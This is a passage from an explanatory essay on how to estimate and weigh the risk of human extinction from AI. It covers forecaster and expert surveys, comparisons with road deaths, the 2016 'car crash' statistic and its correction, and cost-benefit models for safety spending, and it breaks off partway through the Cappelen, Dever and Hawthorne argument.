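Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds after a few months of argument about AI. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview, which those arguments were unlikely to resolve.

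The superforecasters' record of accurate prediction comes mostly from other subjects, and on AI they did worse than the experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. These errors count against any low estimate of extinction risk that depended on slow progress, but they have less bearing on one that depended on people keeping control of powerful systems.

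Since then the superforecasters seem to have adjusted their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey about software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete such tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on this question, so the 2022 gap on extinction may have changed too.

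These forecasts can also be misread. The Institute asked experts on its standing panel, LEAP, what percentage of panellists would later describe AI progress as rapid. The average answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, but a forecast of how many panellists will hold a view doesn't measure how likely that view is to be true. The Institute later corrected the wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

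### What the newest figures refer to

Carlsmith's model, the persuasion tournament and the 2023 survey all predate the current generation of AI systems and are best read as a record of what people thought then. The 2024 AI Impacts survey is the nearest replacement for the 2023 one, though its answers were more than 18 months old when published. Most of the other recent group forecasts concern smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a single harmful event of a size that has many precedents outside AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds.

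Current and former employees of AI companies have also estimated the probability of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, posted his estimate on X in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

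| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | 10% (median) |
| LEAP experts | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% (median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | By the end of 2050 | 70% (median) |
| MIT panel | More than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk |
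| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | Not specified | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70%, reportedly |

These estimates are for different events, though a headline could describe nearly all of them as the chance of an AI catastrophe. The event in the LEAP forecast could kill fifty people, and the MIT panel's definition covers a purely financial loss. Williams's figure is conditional on something he may not expect to happen, so it is not his overall estimate.

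The individuals are not a representative sample of AI researchers either. Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are unrepresentative. AI Impacts thinks its own survey has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

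### When the argument behind a number is wrong

An estimate from a model or an argument is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

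Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments of this quality is flawed, and that if this one is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is about a hundred times the calculated risk and almost all of the total. American physicists made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert.

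The correction matters most for very small numbers. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million has to be almost that sure their reasoning is sound. The correction can raise or lower a moderate estimate. Suppose there is an even chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% is flawed. If the risk given a flawed argument is 1%, the combined figure is 3%. If it is 20%, the combined figure is 12.5%. The formula doesn't provide the risk given a flawed argument, so someone has to judge that separately.

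### Whether governments should use the numbers

International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", and said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates should be kept out of policy because nobody knows how to make them. They don't object to forecasting as research or as a guide for private decisions. But a government that restricts people, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, must justify the restriction to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's hunch does that.

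An estimate of the probability could rest on past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's own judgement. There are no past cases of an AI catastrophe, as the trouble with reference classes shows. A reliable theory could make up for this, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one should occur. There is no similar law for technological progress or for how well governments will handle it. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which the public might trust if forecasters had a good record.

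A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can estimate the chances of extremely rare events. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Saying 1% whenever the true chance is 1 in a million worsens the score by an average of only 0.0001 points per forecast. Saying 60% instead of 70% for a single ordinary event that then happens worsens the score for that forecast by 0.07 points, 700 times as much. A person could therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, in one idealised case, it would take around a trillion forecasts to detect the error.

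They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also give an unlimited penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages them to round small probabilities up.

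Forecasters have replied that governments make forecasts even when they avoid numbers. An official who calls the risk negligible has made a forecast, but a vaguer one. Numbers also let people track how an estimate changes. While some commentators were still dismissing the idea that Russia would invade Ukraine, the estimated chance on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion began.

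Putting numbers on beliefs also lets people check whether those beliefs are consistent with each other. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million and the chance of a major AI-run attack on the power grid at 1%. If the attack happens, their estimate of the catastrophe can rise at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, under the laws of probability. A bigger jump would mean the original figures were inconsistent. Someone who starts at 10% for the catastrophe and 80% for the attack can go no higher than 12.5%. Two people who disagree enormously can at least work out in advance which events should change their minds.

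The Ukraine example is weaker than it looks, because there have been many invasions and the question had an answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for events of that kind. Their point about scoring applies less to the estimates people actually give, because the dispute is mostly between figures like 0.4% and 10% rather than between 1% and 1 in a million. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events that really have a 0.4% chance will expect ten of them and usually see none, so their error would usually show up in an ordinary track record. But a track record can't establish whether skill at answering those questions carries over to extinction, so the lack of similar cases remains the more serious objection.

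On this evidence, a government would be unwise to use 3% or 10% in a calculation as if it were a measured crash rate. Using zero would be just as unwise, because none of these methods can support that much confidence.

### Separating the story from the number

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to improve how people estimate these risks. It argues that the main difficulty comes before anyone chooses a probability, because nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. Under the proposal, one group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group from the insurance industry would estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates, and the cycle would start again.

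American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme had them estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in central Atlanta. It specified the street corner, 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Nobody has carried out that attack, but insurers can estimate their losses from it because they can look up which buildings downwind they cover.

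In the simplest version of the mathematics, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from however many events occur:

average total loss = events per year × years × average loss per event

If underwriters think that an AI-assisted attack on a payment system has a 1 in 200 chance each year and would cost $40 billion, the average loss over ten years is $2 billion. Each time someone invents a scenario and underwriters price it, people can at least argue about an event they had not imagined before.

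Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriter who estimates a story's probability to work independently of the person who writes it. Someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it likely, even though each added detail makes that exact story less likely. An underwriter with no attachment to the story should be harder to convince, so the procedure could lower some estimates as well as raise others.

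However, underwriters have no claims history for unprecedented events, so their probabilities would still be judgements. The method could work quite well for a cyberattack or an engineered disease, where specialists can estimate parts of the damage from smaller cases. It suits extinction less well, because no policyholders would survive to be paid, and pricing it would require putting a value on everyone alive and perhaps on everyone who might have lived later.

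## Comparing the estimate with road deaths

A yearly count of road deaths and a forecast of extinction by 2100 are in different units, so comparing them requires converting one into the other. One way is to calculate how likely extinction would have to be for its expected deaths to equal those from road accidents. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

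### The break-even probability

The WHO fact sheet of May 2026 puts road deaths at about 1.19 million a year, and U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion. On average, then, each person has about a 1 in 6,900 chance of dying on the road in a given year. Suppose that extinction had the same chance of happening in any given year (its annual hazard). Over n years, the chance would add up to:

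chance of extinction = 1 − (1 − annual hazard)ⁿ

For the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, that comes to about 1.1%. A cruder calculation gives the same answer. At 1.19 million deaths a year, road crashes would kill 88 million people over the period, which is 1.1% of 8.2 billion.

Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 1.1% is therefore committed to more expected deaths from AI than from traffic. Running the formula backwards turns other forecasts into yearly figures:

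| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Annual hazard | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1 in 18,500 | 0.44 million | 0.4 |
| 3% | 1 in 2,400 | 3.4 million | 2.8 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,400 | 5.7 million | 4.8 |

The probabilities in the first two rows are close to the median answers of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament. Road deaths fall between the expected deaths in those two rows, so whether AI or traffic has more expected deaths depends on which group one believes. The 5% row is only an illustration, because Carlsmith's 5% and the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers both include outcomes other than extinction.

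Newer road figures hardly change the result. The break-even probability is 1.0% with the 1.16 million deaths that WHO now gives for 2025, and 1.2% with the Global Burden of Disease study's 1.34 million for 2023, reported in Adhiambo (2026), *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*. For an American, whose roads are safer than the world average, it is 0.8%. These differences are much smaller than the differences between the forecasters' estimates.

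The assumption that both hazards stay constant matters more. The death rate on the world's roads fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, or about 1.7% a year. If it kept falling at that pace, the break-even probability would be about 0.6%. The timing of the AI risk matters too. A 1% chance of extinction spread evenly to 2100 means about 1.1 million expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than on the roads. If the whole 1% risk fell within the next ten years, it would mean 8.2 million expected deaths a year over that decade, about seven times as many as on the roads, and none after that.

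Population growth makes little difference to the comparison. The United Nations (2024) projects that the world population will reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Extinction would then kill a quarter more people than it would today, but road deaths would also rise by a quarter if the death rate stayed constant.

### "Five times as likely" as a car crash

In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, based at Oxford University, published a report claiming that an extinction event was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill the average person. The Atlantic built an article around the claim, and other outlets picked it up. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016) put an American's chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395 in any year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. (Geier gives the second figure as 1.2%, but 1 in 120 is 0.8%.) It put the chance of extinction at 0.1% each year, which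 adds up to 9.5% over a century. The yearly figures make extinction about nine times as likely as a fatal crash, and Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* put it at "at least 9.5 times".

The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government. The review did not give people in the far future less weight just because they would live later, but it allowed for the possibility that nobody would be alive to benefit. It assumed a 0.1% chance of this each year, so a benefit a hundred years away counted for about 90.5% of the same benefit today. If that rate held for ever, humanity would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, but the climate calculation did not require accepting that conclusion.

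*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces how the assumption came to be reported as a finding. Sandman is a consultant who advises companies and public bodies on how to talk about risk. The text of the Oxford report said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was literally true. A full-page quotation in the same report called this an "estimate" but kept the condition "if this estimate is correct". The Atlantic's article dropped the condition.

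A critic on Tumblr found the mistake by checking the Stern Review. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, quotes the verdict that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had worked on the report, "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". The Global Priorities Project published a correction with a link to the critique and got The Atlantic to amend its article, but the magazine's note gave the yearly chance as .01, which was ten times too high.

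Sandman gives another example of the same kind of mistake. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control put assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer model, which produced a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News outlets widely reported this as the agency's prediction of deaths from bird flu.

### The statistical objections

In *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article*, Mehta, a statistician who had led risk analysis for US government agencies, attacked the claim on other grounds. Mehta first objected that it mixed periods of different lengths, since the 9.5% covered a century but the average American had only 43 years left to live. This is a good reason not to quote the 9.5% as anyone's personal risk, but it barely changes the comparison, because the chance of dying in a crash is also lower over a shorter period. Over 43 years, the Oxford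 figures give a 4.2% chance of extinction and a 0.46% chance of a fatal crash, which is still about nine to one.

Mehta also objected to treating both hazards as constant. Crashes account for a larger share of deaths among the young than among the old. He argued that extinction, by contrast, should be less likely in the early years of any century, because such events come hundreds of years apart, and he cut the risk by two-thirds to allow for this. That seems to be a mistake, because an event that strikes at random once every 300 years on average is as likely to strike next year as in any later year. The hazard would rise only if something made it rise. That may well be the case for AI, since people are still developing the systems, but it isn't for asteroids.

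His other objections are smaller, and none is as damaging as the Tumblr critic's point that nobody had estimated the 0.1%. He noted that adding a new cause of death reduces deaths from the existing causes, because a person can die only once. With a 4% risk, though, the reduction is slight. He also objected to the rounding, since 0.1% could stand for anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, or from 4.9% to 13.9% over a century. He complained too that the report relied on unlikely scenarios, such as 6°C of warming.

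Catastrophes short of extinction can be counted. The Oxford report defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Sandman counts only two in history, both pandemics, and Mehta also counts two in the past two thousand years. Two events in two thousand years is a rate of 0.1% a year. If such an event killed exactly a tenth of humanity, each person's yearly chance of dying in one would be 0.01%, about the same as an American's chance of dying in a road crash. This partly supports taking pandemics as seriously as traffic, but most people survived both events, so the count can't be used to estimate a rate for extinction.

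Sandman thinks the correction didn't undermine the report's main point, which is that people take precautions against crashes even though a fatal one is unlikely, so they could also take precautions against extinction. This airbag argument doesn't require extinction to be more likely than a crash.

### "Fifteen times" as likely

In *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, Leigh (2021), an economist and member of the Australian parliament, made the larger claim that if humanity has a one in six chance of being wiped out in the coming century, the typical Australian is fifteen times more likely to die in a species-ending catastrophe than in a car crash. His multiple implies a 1.1% chance of dying in a crash, which is roughly the risk over a hundred years at the current American rate.

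The one-in-six figure is Toby Ord's and, unlike the Stern Review's figure, is a real estimate. But it covers existential catastrophe from all causes, including catastrophes that leave people alive, and Leigh treats all of it as the risk of death. He did so again in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), which defines extinction as the loss of the whole species and gives its odds as Ord's one in six.

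The same lecture gives Ord's figure for AI alone as about 10% over the century. The average person would have a 1.4% chance of dying on the world's roads over the same period. So if about one in seven of the AI catastrophes in Ord's 10% killed everyone, the expected deaths from AI would equal those from road accidents. If all of them did, the expected deaths from AI would be about seven times as high. Ord's total doesn't separate out the catastrophes that would kill everyone, so the true multiple could be anywhere from zero to about seven.

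### A 41% share of early deaths

In 2022 a 23-year-old British man, writing online under a pseudonym, worked out what was most likely to kill him within 30 years. He took a forecast that gave AGI a little under an even chance of arriving by 2052, and multiplied it by Carlsmith's 7.9% chance of catastrophe once such systems exist. That gave a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI. British life tables, which show how many people die at each age, gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from everything else. AI's share was therefore:

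3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

AI's share of the risk sounds alarming partly because few people die between 23 and 53. It would have been much smaller for a man of 70. The calculation also assumes the young man would die in every catastrophe in Carlsmith's model, although the model is about humanity losing power. It leaves out other disasters too. One reader suggested a 0.39% yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, with a 50% chance that a British person would die in it. That gives a 5.7% chance of dying in such a war over 30 years, which is more than his risk from all ordinary causes. Adding it would cut AI's share to 25%. The writer accepted the point and added a caveat.

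Much of the discussion was about the author's chart, which showed the two risks side by side. A critic thought this misleading because the medical figures came from counting deaths, while the AI figure was a prediction of something that had never happened. The author replied that life tables are also used to make predictions, and that using them for the next 30 years assumes medicine will not advance and there will be no large war or worse pandemic. In his view the two numbers differed in reliability, but both were chances of dying, and a government that couldn't compare such numbers could not weigh nuclear war against everyday dangers.

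Other critics wanted the chart to show the margin of error. If the AI figure is ten times too high, AI's share falls to about 6%, and if it is ten times too low, the share rises to 87%. One critic thought a tenfold error was a generous assumption for something so speculative. The author doubted that a range such as 0.5% to 50% means much. A range around a measured quantity, such as a length, describes where the true value may lie, but a probability already expresses uncertainty. He thought putting error bars on a made-up probability would make it look more rigorous than it was.

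He was right that an uncertain number can be compared with a firm one. People do this whenever they decide whether to fly home before a storm that may not come. But the critics were more convincing about the chart. Drawing the two bars alike suggests that the evidence behind them is similarly strong, and a reader who learns that the share could be anything from 6% to 87% will not conclude that AI is the thing most likely to kill a young man. A break-even figure partly avoids this problem because it relies only on the count of road deaths and leaves readers to judge whether the chance of extinction is above or below it.

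### Why equal expected deaths are not equal risks

If the chance of extinction by 2100 were 1.1%, it would have the same expected deaths as the roads, but the two risks would still be very different. Road deaths happen mostly independently of one another, which helps keep the yearly total steady, whereas extinction either kills everyone or doesn't happen.

The standard deviation, the typical distance of a result from its average, shows how large the difference is. If road deaths are independent and average 1.19 million a year, the standard deviation is about 1,100 deaths. For an extinction hazard with the same average, it is nearly 100 million.

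Independence also makes insurance possible. The Australian Treasury lecture puts the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, which lets insurers set a premium and cities decide how many firefighters to hire. Most houses don't burn in any one year, so their owners' premiums can pay for the ones that do. Insurance couldn't work this way for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

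People also can't learn about extinction risk from experience as they can about road deaths. If road deaths rose tenfold, hospitals would notice within days. But a decade without an extinction would be 99.9% likely at the break-even hazard and still 98.6% likely at ten times that hazard, so it would provide little evidence about which hazard was correct.

Epidemics and wars fall between car crashes and extinction. Most kill few people, but a handful kill so many that they account for much of the total. Statisticians call such risks fat-tailed. Road deaths are thin-tailed, because no single crash can add much to the year's total. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, has argued that people should not compare death tolls across the two kinds. Traffic deaths will not rise a hundredfold next year, but deaths from a new disease could. So the fact that a new disease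 has killed fewer people so far than road crashes is weak evidence that it is less dangerous.

A formula that statisticians often use for fat tails, the Pareto distribution, shows why the record is such a poor guide. Here m is the size of the smallest event counted:

chance that an event kills more than x people = (m / x)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. For example, one kind of disaster might kill at least 1,000 people once a year. If α is 1, a disaster ten times as large is ten times as rare, and one that would kill 8.2 billion people has a yearly chance of 1 in 8.2 million. If α is 0.5, that chance is 1 in 2,900, more than twice a person's yearly risk of dying on the road. A few decades of data may not be enough to tell which exponent is right, because the largest disasters are the most likely to be missing from the record.

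*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits Pareto curves to war deaths from 1400 to 2000, separately for smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. Its author had earlier fitted other curves to later data and found astronomically low yearly chances of extinction. Such results assume that the pattern among wars that left most people alive continues up to a war that kills everyone. There is no such pattern to extend for AI. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, human extinction would require events that have been either very improbable in the past or entirely unprecedented.

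Taleb's argument is a good reply to someone who dismisses the risk from AI because AI has killed far fewer people than cars, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of that risk. We would expect a short record to contain no disasters whether the danger were large and rare or nonexistent.

### How people react to the comparison

In 1987, Sandman used two imaginary hazards to describe the difference between chronic and catastrophic risks. Hazard A kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. Hazard B has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. The expected deaths are the same, since a tenth of 5,000 is 500 over the decade, or 50 a year. Sandman judged that the public would probably accept A but certainly not B.

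He calls the difference "outrage", meaning how much a risk upsets people, regardless of how much harm it is likely to do. Dangers that are unfamiliar, memorable or imposed on people tend to cause more of it. On that basis, we would expect people to worry far more about extinction than about driving, as they worry more about plane crashes than car crashes. But they wear seat belts and do almost nothing about extinction.

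Sandman offers several explanations. A driver can slow down or buy a safer car, but few people can think of anything to do about an AI takeover, and most don't feel that preventing one is their job. Some find the prospect too frightening to think about. Many treat a very small chance as zero, especially for a disaster larger than any they have heard of. Others dislike the proposed remedy. In the 1980s, when he campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons, some of his audience agreed that the arms race might end in mass extinction but feared Soviet domination more. He expects the benefits of AI to have a similar effect, because people who want something tend to decide that it is safe.

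He also says that people who are torn about an unlikely disaster tend to focus on whichever side of it the speaker neglects. If someone tells them how terrible it would be, they answer that it will probably never happen, and if someone assures them that it is very unlikely, they think about how terrible it would be. A campaigner who says extinction is likelier than a car crash may therefore prompt an undecided listener to look for reasons why it isn't.

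In Sandman's experience, people mostly judge a risk to be serious because they are upset about it, and teaching them the statistics does "shockingly little good". He believes that drivers started wearing seat belts more to avoid a fine and to set an example for children who had learned at school to make a fuss about seat belts than because they feared dying. He bases these views on some forty years of advising clients and cites few experiments. If he is right, the 2016 comparison would have persuaded few people even if its number had been sound.

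## When a low probability justifies safety work

A precaution is worth buying if its benefit exceeds its cost, which can be true even when the disaster is unlikely. Suppose, in round numbers, that a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash each year, that the car lasts 15 years, and that its airbag prevents 11% of driver deaths. The airbag then has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of ever saving the driver, yet it can easily be worth its price.

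The general rule is that a safety measure is worthwhile if:

cut in probability × people affected × value of a statistical life > cost

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, though purchases of smoke alarms, bike helmets and airbags provide similar evidence. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At that value, the airbag is worth about $1,900 to the driver.

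The same rule applies to extinction. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 would save 3,400 expected lives among 340 million Americans, a benefit worth about $40 billion at the 2021 figure. Adjusting for the rise in prices since then, roughly a fifth, would bring the value of a life to about $14 million and the benefit to about $48 billion. So the airbag argument is correct on this point, and a low probability is not in itself an objection to safety work.

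### Why bigger disasters have a lower threshold

Price calls his principle that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities "big bang, low bar". It follows from the rule, which we can rearrange to give the lowest probability at which a measure pays for itself:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × value of the lives at stake)

Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk of a disaster. If the disaster would kill a million Americans, the programme is worth its cost only if the disaster has at least an 8.5% chance of happening. If it would kill all 340 million, a chance of 1 in 4,000 is enough.

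Price also points to how institutions weigh one kind of error against another. Emergency departments admit many people who aren't having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is would be much worse. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For AI, he thinks wrongly dismissing the danger would be the far worse mistake. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk to our species that we should accept from AI.

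That limit is a standard for how safe AI should be. It doesn't help a government choose between programmes, since a programme that removes none of the risk isn't worth paying for, however likely disaster is.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply the rule to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for the three dangers gives them a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. (Ord's 10% for AI is for existential catastrophe, so it isn't strictly an estimate of this event.)

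They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at only $7 million per life. Even if the government pays everything at the start, gets the whole benefit at the end and discounts that benefit by 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion. With their main figure for the value of a life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point cut they think more likely, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. Under a stricter standard of $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, which just covers the cost.

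Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave people who have not been born yet out of their calculation, which relies only on living people's interest in staying alive. Many advocates of work on existential risk argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't act on that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject such sacrifices.

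Most of the money in this package would go to pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get a very small share, at most $10 billion. The pandemic measures can be justified separately by past events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures would cost. A reader could accept the whole package for this reason and still doubt that the AI part is worth funding.

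On the same cautious assumptions, the AI part alone would have to save about 2,800 expected American lives to justify $10 billion, which means cutting the chance of extinction by about 1 in 120,000. If the risk is 3% by 2100, as experts in the persuasion tournament estimated, and is spread evenly over the period, the money would have to remove about 0.2% of the coming decade's risk. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4%, it would have to remove about 1.6%. Someone who accepts the lower estimate could still favour the spending if they think the work is reasonably effective.

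### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) reaches much larger sums. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

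His model has a single moment of danger, ten years away. Until then people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on reducing the risk. His baseline assumptions are:

- The chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and a second year's GDP removes half of what is left.
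- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The risk that remains is therefore:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

The best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. If the initial risk is 0.1%, or if the money is only a fifth as effective, the best choice is to spend nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2% and most of the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

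These results fail a check against the simple rule. Under the baseline assumptions, spending a full year's GDP costs about $85,000 per American and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth only $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 41 cents each. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If so, correcting this would reduce the best level of spending under the baseline assumptions from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

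Safety work could still be worthwhile, because Jones chose the baseline effectiveness himself and has no data for it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that is $3.1 trillion. At $10 million a life, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%. Under Jones's baseline it would achieve only about a third of that reduction, so safety work would have to be about three times as effective as he assumes for the spending to be worthwhile.

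### Nobody has measured the effect

Both calculations therefore depend on how much a given amount of safety work reduces the risk, but neither is based on evidence of that effect. In his simulations, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing in whatever we are uncertain about. They claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. They call this a low bar and say it seems plausible to them. It may well be, but it is a judgement about the whole package, with no separate figure for AI.

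The comparison with airbags is weakest here, because engineers could measure what an airbag did. Even with data from crash tests and some cars on the road, NHTSA's 1977 forecast of lives saved per year was more than four times its later estimate for 2017. Shulman and Thornley's preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points is about eight times what their package needs to break even on the cautious assumptions, so the package would still break even if that figure were as overstated as NHTSA's forecast. But there is no reason to expect a guess about AI safety research to be even that accurate.

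William Coleman's proposed trial of passive restraints could have produced a useful count of deaths within a few years, but no trial of AI safety research could count the extinctions it prevented. Researchers can test whether a technique makes a current AI system behave better, but someone still has to judge how much it would help prevent a disaster involving a more powerful system.

The cost of safety work can also be hard to estimate. A research grant costs roughly what the government pays for it, but slowing down AI also delays whatever good it would do, including any cures for disease. Jones found in an earlier paper that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also lowers ordinary mortality. An airbag, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to give up driving. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman concedes that campaigners' proposals for dealing with extinction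 risks are far more debatable than the precautions against a car crash.

The airbag argument therefore can't show whether a particular programme is worth the money. A government could reasonably fund cheap research based on a rough guess about its effect, but it should want much better evidence before spending 1% of GDP.

### Could safety work make things worse?

Both calculations also assume that safety work reduces the risk, or at worst does nothing. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument that safety work could increase the risk. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so if she gets it, the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

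Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

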